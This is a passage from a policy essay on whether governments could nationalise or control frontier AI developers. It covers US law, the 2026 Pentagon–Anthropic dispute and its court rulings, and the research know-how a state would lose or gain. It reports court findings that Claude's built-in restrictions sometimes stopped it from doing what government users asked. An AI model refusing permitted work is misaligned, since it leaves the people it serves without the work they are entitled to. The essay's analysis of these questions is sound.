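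The Fable directive showed how vulnerable a developer can be even with no state shareholder. A company in Anthropic's position could still expose abuse by officials or by a rival they favoured, but it would have to expect retaliation through export controls, contracts or permits. Supporters of competition need courts and laws that would let such a company speak out and keep operating. Without them, every private company that saw the abuse might have the same reason to keep quiet.

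## Does US law let the government take over an AI company?

American law protects an AI developer's property fairly well, but protects its business with the government much less. Congress could nationalise a developer if it paid the owners. A president acting alone almost certainly could not, except perhaps under a little-used statute on military orders. Officials can use other laws to delay a model's release, keep it from foreigners, give the government priority access to it, or ban its developer from defence work. None of these laws clearly lets them take the model's weights or tell a research team what to build.

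### Nationalisation by act of Congress

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which courts usually set at market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. Developers guard their model weights as trade secrets, so the government would probably have to pay for the weights as well as for buildings and chips.

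A nationalisation act could give the government all six control rights, although researchers could still resign because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. The main obstacle is the price the government would have to pay for companies as valuable as OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could not easily lower it by announcing the takeover and waiting for investors to sell, because courts generally ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes.

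Congress could pay less if it took something short of full ownership. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and a 1918 act promised the owners yearly payments based on their average operating income over three earlier years. The government returned the railways in 1920. Congress could rent AI companies in the same way for the length of an emergency. It could also take only a copy of a model's weights, though a court would struggle to value the copy. The developer would still have its model, but under *Monsanto* much of a trade secret's value lies in the right to exclude others. The government would reply that it did not intend to compete for the developer's customers.

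### Seizure by presidential order

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to seize private factories at home to keep them running. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing such seizures and decided against it.

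Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. A president's authority to seize an AI developer today would be uncertain at best, because Congress has passed no law allowing it, and the proposals that mention nationalisation call only for a plan. A president might not win by arguing that superintelligence is a graver emergency than a steel strike, since Truman lost even though the country was at war and needed the steel.

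Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If a company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant and run it. Truman did not rely on this law, and his lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions. No court has decided whether a military AI model counts as an article or a data centre as a plant. Even if both do, the government could operate the data centre only to fill its order. It would not own the company or direct the rest of its research.

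Courts may also find it harder to undo a seizure of model weights than a seizure of steel mills. The government returned the mills to their owners after the 1952 ruling. Officials who held a model for even a day could copy it, and a judge who later ordered them to delete every copy would have trouble checking that they had.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act doesn't let the president seize a company. The original 1950 law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The president can still make a company accept orders that promote national defence and fill them before its other orders. He can also decide who gets scarce materials, services and facilities, which might let him move chips or data-centre capacity from one developer to another. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison,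 or both.

The government can most easily use this power to get access to a model. If a developer already sells a model, the government has a good argument that it can buy the same model on the same terms and be served first. It has a weaker argument for changing the terms. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject a priority order from a customer that won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. A developer could say its limits on military use are among those terms. Officials could answer that the act exists to override a supplier's preferences in an emergency. The department could also rewrite its rules.

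Ordering a different model is harder still, because the same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, imagines such a dispute. The Pentagon obtains an existing version of Claude and then the latest one, but the latest one refuses some military tasks. The Pentagon demands an equally intelligent version without the refusals. Anthropic replies that nobody can compel it to supply a product that doesn't exist. It adds that the Pentagon cannot specify the product, because nobody fully understands how training a model to behave well affects its intelligence.

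The government could counter that Anthropic already offers retraining as a service, because it has trained special models for national security customers. Anthropic could also claim that forcing it to change what its model will say violates its First Amendment right to free speech. No court has settled these questions. However, the act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to assign researchers to a government project.

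jhallard disclaims any legal analysis and assumes that a sufficiently determined government will change whatever rules stand in its way. Congress certainly could change them. But a president would need votes for that, and the incoming Democratic majority might not provide them.

### Export controls and secrecy laws

Export controls can restrict a model's release, access to it and the work of foreign staff, as they did when the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Fable 5. They are also difficult to challenge in court, because the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. But the controls only let officials keep a model away from people, not obtain it for themselves or choose the company's next project.

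Secrecy law gives the government only limited control over AI research, because it covers little of what AI developers do. The ordinary rules for classifying documents apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private company's discovery doesn't become a state secret just because it is dangerous. Officials can classify work that they pay for, which gives them some control over publication and staff on defence projects, but the rules don't cover the company's commercial research.

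The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order private inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent would harm national security. Several thousand such orders are in force, and inventors subject to them can ask for compensation. But the government can issue an order only if the inventor has applied for a patent, and a developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets doesn't have to apply.

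The Atomic Energy Act has a much broader rule for nuclear secrets, which lawyers call "born secret". Information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The government used the rule in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications revealed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

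A model that could explain how to build a hydrogen bomb might fall under this rule, and officials might then restrict its release. The rule does not cover the rest of AI research. Congress could pass a similar law for dangerous training methods, but it would be much harder to apply, because private companies have produced most of the important AI methods and published many of them, whereas the government paid for most of the secret nuclear research in the 1940s.

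### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

A government needs few special laws to use its power as a customer. It can choose its suppliers and set terms, including which uses are permitted, and a company that dislikes those terms can sell to someone else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a disagreement of this kind. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin found most of the facts undisputed.

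American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human making the decision.

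That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, and he thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

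Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract. Officials also grew suspicious of Anthropic after one of its executives questioned Claude's role in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

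On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first meant calling Claude a danger to national security and the second meant calling it essential to national security.

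Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

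The Pentagon formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. Yet the next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close here", but they never reached an agreement. By then several departments had cut off access to Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company feared that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

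Other parts of the government still wanted the company's products. In April the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, while the White House discussed further collaboration. Judge Lin later cited this as a reason to doubt that officials really thought the company might sabotage them.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the newer of the two laws sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the bans before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits, the appeals judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict and saw the harm to Anthropic as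 mainly financial.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
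| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Other orders under review | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Fair procedure | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down the designation and both bans | Upheld the ban on Claude in Pentagon systems and defence work |

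Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Congress wrote § 3252 in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems from hidden sabotage. Lin concluded that a company openly arguing about its contract is not an adversary. The government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to sabotage anything, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

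The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 doesn't require an adversary. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" still meant something underhand, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage. Katsas disagreed, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever its motive. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", RedState reported.

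Katsas is plainly right that "any person" includes an American company, but his reading of "manipulate" is more doubtful. Under that reading, every leading developer manipulates its products, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Officials must still find that the risk is significant and that a ban is necessary, but judges who defer to them on national security will seldom overrule those findings. Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor would now have to obey the defence secretary or risk being labelled a national security threat.

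The courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Michael's memo had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found this wrong, because the company has no access to its models once the military has installed them. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The majority in Washington worried more about what Anthropic might do when training the model. MeriTalk quotes the majority's fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic could train a model to refuse before the military installs it.

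*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin considered one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than a government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. This is weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. Still, a commander who needs a weapon to fire has good reason to worry about restrictions based on its supplier's judgement, and testing cannot cover every situation in a war.

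The courts' disagreement over free speech was about the government's motive, not the different laws they applied. The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, rather than for its views on AI policy. Lin decided that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She pointed to their public insults and to a memo that listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. She also noted the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, signing the contract would not have spared the company from punishment.

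Lin had stronger evidence of retaliation because she was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. If the government had only wanted a more cooperative supplier, it had no need to forbid a military contractor from using Claude in an unrelated commercial business. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that ban. One of them told a judge that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement measures in § 3252, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

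Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic its unclassified reasons and let it respond before acting, since officials had not shown any urgency. The D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough. It also treated some procedural lapses as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reasoning gives a company little protection when the official has already made a decision.

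### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

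On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the ruling could apply to any AI company that sells to the Pentagon. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few requests for a rehearing.

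The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Once it does, the losing side could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Lin's ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal.

### What the Pentagon gained and what it did not

For now, the two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of Pentagon systems and other contractors' work for the Pentagon. It can still sell to civilian agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude in the rest of their business. The ban therefore costs Anthropic money but does not threaten its survival. The company feared losing billions on the assumption that the wider bans would also survive.

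A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have given in, so the threat of a designation can give officials some control over permitted uses even if they never carry it out. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it at about the time Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. Even so, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. They could expect their own employers to face the same demand.

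But a ban on Claude leaves the military without Claude once the phase-out ends, rather than with a version that will do what Anthropic refused. Hegseth's only threat to compel the company's services was to use the Defense Production Act, which he never did. None of his orders transferred the company's weights, released its staff from their employer or required a new training run.

In one respect, the Pentagon already had more control than the argument over terms suggested. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see what military users typed, so only the contract barred officials from trying Claude for a forbidden purpose, though the model might have refused. But an installed model doesn't improve, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model to replace it. jhallard expects a model obtained under compulsion to fall behind the best commercial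 ones within three months. To get a better Claude without the refusals, the Pentagon would need people who were able and willing to train one.

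## Would a takeover give the state a working research team?

A government that took over an AI developer would get what the company owns and what its staff have written down. It could copy the weights, code, stored training data and records of past experiments within days. Computing clusters are harder to take, because developers rent much of their capacity. Anthropic uses machines that belong to Amazon and Google, so the state would have to take over Anthropic's contracts or reach an agreement with the owners.

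Even if the law allowed the takeover, researchers could still resign, investors could stop investing and customers could leave. OpenAI's board had formal control of the company when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him. A government could deter a rival from hiring the whole team, but the staff would still be free to resign.

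### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some of what those employees know exists only in their heads. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses definitions from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear weapons design. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can pass to a stranger in a document. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. At an AI developer, the training code is explicit, while a researcher's sense of which unusual fluctuations in a training run will correct themselves and which will ruin the model is mostly tacit.

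*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge of weapons design can die out. If nuclear designers stopped work and taught no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

Running an existing AI model takes little of this knowledge. Many organisations run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without speaking to the people who trained them. A defence ministry could run a seized model the same way if it had the weights, suitable chips and competent engineers.

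Training a better model is much harder because there is no settled recipe. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and disappointing training runs that take intricate work to diagnose. Researchers also choose designs under time pressure, and one choice can limit the company's options a year later. An official reading the code could see what the team chose, but often not why it rejected the alternatives.

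Newcomers can sometimes recreate tacit knowledge. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but it took about three years, which would be far too long in AI. They also never had to build the bomb, and Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists much else that a country needs, including institutions that can manage a large construction project.

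A rich organisation can rebuild an AI team faster than that. Meta lured researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and released Muse Spark in April 2026, less than a year after the hiring spree. The model scored 155 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, less than three points below the best model on the index at the time. This result weakens jhallard's use of Meta as a warning, which was based on the company still not having rejoined the leaders by early 2026.

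Chips alone do not seem to be enough. Leicht points out in *The Moonshot* that xAI has plenty and now rents computing power to Anthropic. A government could probably buy its way back to the frontier eventually, but it would pay private-sector prices for a new team after paying for the old one.

### How long a seized model would keep its edge

If a government seized the best available model on the day of its release, ran it on secure machines and never improved it, the government would keep its advantage until someone published an equally good model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. If that lag stayed constant, anyone could download an equally good model about four months after the seizure. A model seized two months after its release would keep its advantage for only about two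 more months, while one seized before release might keep it longer.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI considers an open-weight model to have caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. In cyber operations, where governments especially want an edge, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October.

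The seized company's lead over open-weight developers lasts longer if some of the team stays and keeps improving the model. Suppose open-weight developers make one month of progress each month, while the company makes half a month's progress because half its researchers have left. Its lead shrinks by half a month each month, so a four-month lead lasts eight months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − s) months if the team works at a fraction s of its old speed.

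| Team's speed after the takeover | Edge if the lead is 4 months | Edge if the lead is 6 months | Edge if the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody improves the model | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| A quarter of the old speed | About 5 months | 8 months | About 11 months |
| Half the old speed | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters of the old speed | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |

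A team that lost half its staff might still work at well over half its former speed, because the remaining researchers would share the same computing power among fewer people. But jhallard thinks the departure of three or four essential people within a month could force several research groups to reorganise, which would slow down colleagues who wanted to stay. If moving to a secure site also stopped all research for two months, a half-speed team with a four-month lead would stay ahead for six months instead of eight.

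The calculation assumes that open-weight developers would continue at their present pace. Some of them train their models on the answers of closed models, so a takeover that slowed the leading company might slow them too. The calculation also leaves out private rivals, which would probably overtake a frozen model sooner than open-weight developers would.

A model still works after better ones appear. jhallard accepts that armed forces often prefer a reliable system to the newest one, and a model that was no longer being improved could summarise intelligence reports for years. Relying on such a model would be a greater handicap in cyber operations, where an opponent with a better one might find the important flaws first.

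### How the Manhattan Project got its scientists

Supporters of a national project often cite the Manhattan Project, in which the US government assembled a team with the help of the scientists' usual employers rather than taking over an existing bomb company. The army owned the main sites and set the goal, while universities and companies hired most of the staff and ran the work. The University of California operated Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

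Even in wartime, the government had to bargain with scientists it could not replace. The army wanted to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, badly wanted the help of two physicists, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who objected that research would suffer under military discipline. The laboratory stayed civilian. Bacher joined, but told Oppenheimer that if the army ever took charge, his letter of acceptance should be treated as his resignation from that day.

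Fear of a German bomb led many scientists to join the Manhattan Project, especially physicists who had fled Europe. Historians usually name Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb. Once Japan surrendered, many others wanted to go home. Oppenheimer resigned in October 1945, and several of his senior colleagues were back at universities within months.

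Contractors still run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The government owns the sites and decides what work to fund, but a university, a company or a partnership employs the scientists. When a new partnership took over the Los Alamos contract in 2018, most of the staff kept their jobs under a new employer.

A government that took over an AI company could copy this arrangement. The state would own the weights and clusters, and a contractor could pay researchers more than the civil service does. The national laboratory that Schneier and Sanders propose would lack that advantage because it would pay civil service salaries. But the obvious contractor would be the company's existing managers, since few others could run it, and they would then keep much of their bargaining power.

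The rest of the comparison is weaker. A physicist who wanted to work on an American atomic bomb in 1943 could work only for the state, which supplied both the money and the uranium. AI expertise and capital are mostly in private hands. A researcher who dislikes the new owner can join a competitor, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. If the government took over every American developer, the researcher could still start a company in another field or retire.

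Replacing the private money would be difficult too. Epoch AI projected in June that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. Not all of that is for frontier AI, but it is about five times the $150 billion a year that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost today. jhallard thinks a public fight with the government would scare investors away from a developer that had already promised to buy billions of dollars of computing power. Officials might have to guarantee those contracts to stop the company from collapsing. A secret project would also lose most of the developer's customers, whose requests and complaints help researchers improve the next model.

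A whole company could not easily move abroad to escape a takeover. Redwood Research argues that the government would notice and could stop such a move, because it would involve hundreds or thousands of staff and millions of chips. But a single researcher needs only a job offer and a plane ticket to leave, and losing even a few could hurt the team.

### What AI staff did in 2026

No government has tried to nationalise a frontier developer, so the closest evidence is how staff reacted to military contracts. In February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, more than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" made a similar demand of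 Google and OpenAI, and soon had more than 600 signatures from Google and 90 from OpenAI, according to Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup*.

Both companies went ahead with Pentagon deals. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had built up OpenAI's robotics group, resigned in March because she thought the company had announced its deal before properly defining the limits. OpenAI told NPR that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (*OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026).

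In April, about 600 Google employees petitioned against classified military work. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* lists three researchers who later left DeepMind. One, the safety researcher Alex Turner, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon contract. Another, Andreas Kirsch, thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified settings. Google says its agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

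The third, Sofia Liguori, had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract in April, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. A government that counted only resignations would have missed those months of absence. jhallard expects similar losses after a takeover, with staff working fewer late nights, communicating more slowly and writing more paperwork to protect themselves.

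Four departures are still very few. Nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter against military work in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Those figures imply a workforce of about 4,000. Most of those who object to military work have evidently stayed. Staff also seem to have less influence than they did in 2018, when protests led Google to let a Pentagon contract lapse.

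But a takeover would be a much harder test. An engineer can't ignore a new owner the way they can ignore a contract that somebody else is working on. The February letters asked for limits on military uses, and Kalinowski wrote that AI has "an important role in national security". The government might therefore keep more of the team by accepting those limits, but it would have to give up some of the control over permitted uses that had made it want the company.

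### Pay and citizenship

Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year in basic pay. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, thinks that supporters of public AI misunderstand the problem if they believe more money would solve it. But pay is certainly part of the problem. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, rejects the idea that a government could find "more affordable mission-driven staff" for AI work.

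Congress could pay private-sector salaries. A thousand researchers at an average of $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, a small fraction of the price of a company like OpenAI. But buying out the shareholders might encourage people to leave. Many researchers own shares in their employer, and a fair price would make some of them rich while removing the prospect of further gains. According to jhallard, a surprising fraction of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and they care more about the mission, their standing among colleagues and the problems they work on than about money.

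Security clearance requirements would exclude others, whatever the pay. The United States normally gives clearances only to citizens, and jhallard says, without giving a figure, that a meaningful share of frontier developers' staff are on visas. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Liguori is Italian. A project that moved all its work into classified rooms would immediately lose people like her unless officials made exceptions.

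US officials made many exceptions for foreign scientists in the 1940s. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the Manhattan Project team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British, gave the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, so security officials could also cite the project as a reason to refuse exceptions.

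The government could also use visas to keep staff, by renewing them quickly for people at approved laboratories and slowly for everyone else. jhallard warns that threatening foreign researchers' right to work might do more damage than seizing chips. Some would leave the country, and the Chinese government has the same worry about researchers at its own companies.

### If AI does the research

A crisis could make a takeover easier, because researchers who would resist one in peacetime might volunteer after a foreign attack, as physicists did in the 1940s. A government that relied on their patriotism would still need a plan for keeping them after the danger passed.

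Automation could permanently reduce the state's need for those researchers. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also says Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to produce that second figure and people still supervised the work. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September, but Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

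If the trend continues, more of the team's skill will be in the weights, which a government can seize. Officials who held a company's best internal model and its clusters could keep research going after many of the staff had left, so s in the calculation above would stay close to 1. jhallard accepts that this would undermine the case against a takeover. A company with 200 irreplaceable researchers is likely to break under pressure, whereas one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and governments know how to replace or pressure executives. jhallard calls the strategy of waiting until research is automated "nationalization by patience".

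Writing code is probably easier to automate than deciding which experiments are worth a month of computing time. If the last 50 researchers left after automation are the ones who make those decisions well, they may keep a lot of leverage. Losing any one of them would hurt more than losing a researcher does today, though the government would have far fewer people to persuade or pay.

Until the government acted, though, it would face the danger that Aschenbrenner described, of a chief executive who no longer needs employees' help.

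## How much control do state ties already give in China, the Gulf and India?

If a takeover might drive away the people who make an AI team valuable, a government may do better to control the team through ties it already has. Beijing has many ways to pressure a company, but each affects particular decisions, and few affect the research itself. Many American analysts nevertheless think China already controls its AI teams this way, and that its private AI companies effectively belong to the state.

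### How Beijing's levers work

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and China's company law requires the company to support that organisation's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the committee's formal job is to check that managers follow the law and party policy, and it has no vote on what researchers work on. Managers still have good reason to listen to it, because its members can report to the officials who grant licences and loans.

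Golden shares give the state a formal say in a company for very little money. In 2021 a state-owned firm bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both deals concerned businesses that distribute news and video, so they are better evidence of censorship than of control of AI research.

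State investment funds usually hold ordinary shares. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) started in January 2025, and many cities run their own. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that government funds back AI companies with weaker early results than those private investors choose, and that private investors then tend to invest in them too. Such funds help decide which teams survive, but have less influence over a surviving team's week-to-week work.

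Registration gives the Chinese state its clearest control over release. Since August 2023, a developer has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public in China a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The technical standard for these assessments requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. Officials had approved 117 models by April 2024. But the rules exempt research and internal use, so a team can train a model without permission and needs approval only before offering it to the public in China.

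Security reviews can hurt a company much more. In 2021 China's internet regulator opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. It ordered app stores to remove Didi's app and a year later fined the company about $1.2 billion. An AI developer that wants foreign investors now has to consider what officials might do after the deal.

The Chinese state also influences who gets computing power. According to The Cairo Review, the commission that supervises the country's largest state-owned companies is pressing them to invest more in computing, and the current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease it. A private developer that needs a large cluster may therefore have to rent it from a state company. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the government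 recently issued guidance to limit Chinese developers' use of foreign chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on domestic chips.

As a customer, the Chinese state influences companies mostly through rewards. It offers subsidies, tax incentives and other benefits to encourage civilian technology companies to adapt their products for the military, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

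Limits on travel and foreign takeovers stop know-how from leaving China. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. Chinese officials opened a review, reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China, and prohibited the sale in April 2026. The move to Singapore had not put the company beyond Beijing's reach, because officials could still keep its founders from leaving when they were in China.

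### A state institute, a part-owned company and a private one

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is closer to a government department than any other well-known Chinese laboratory. The science ministry and the city of Beijing backed its founding in 2018, and the state can direct its work through budgets and appointments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, has a similar relationship with the city of Shanghai. Both publish many of their models for anyone to download.

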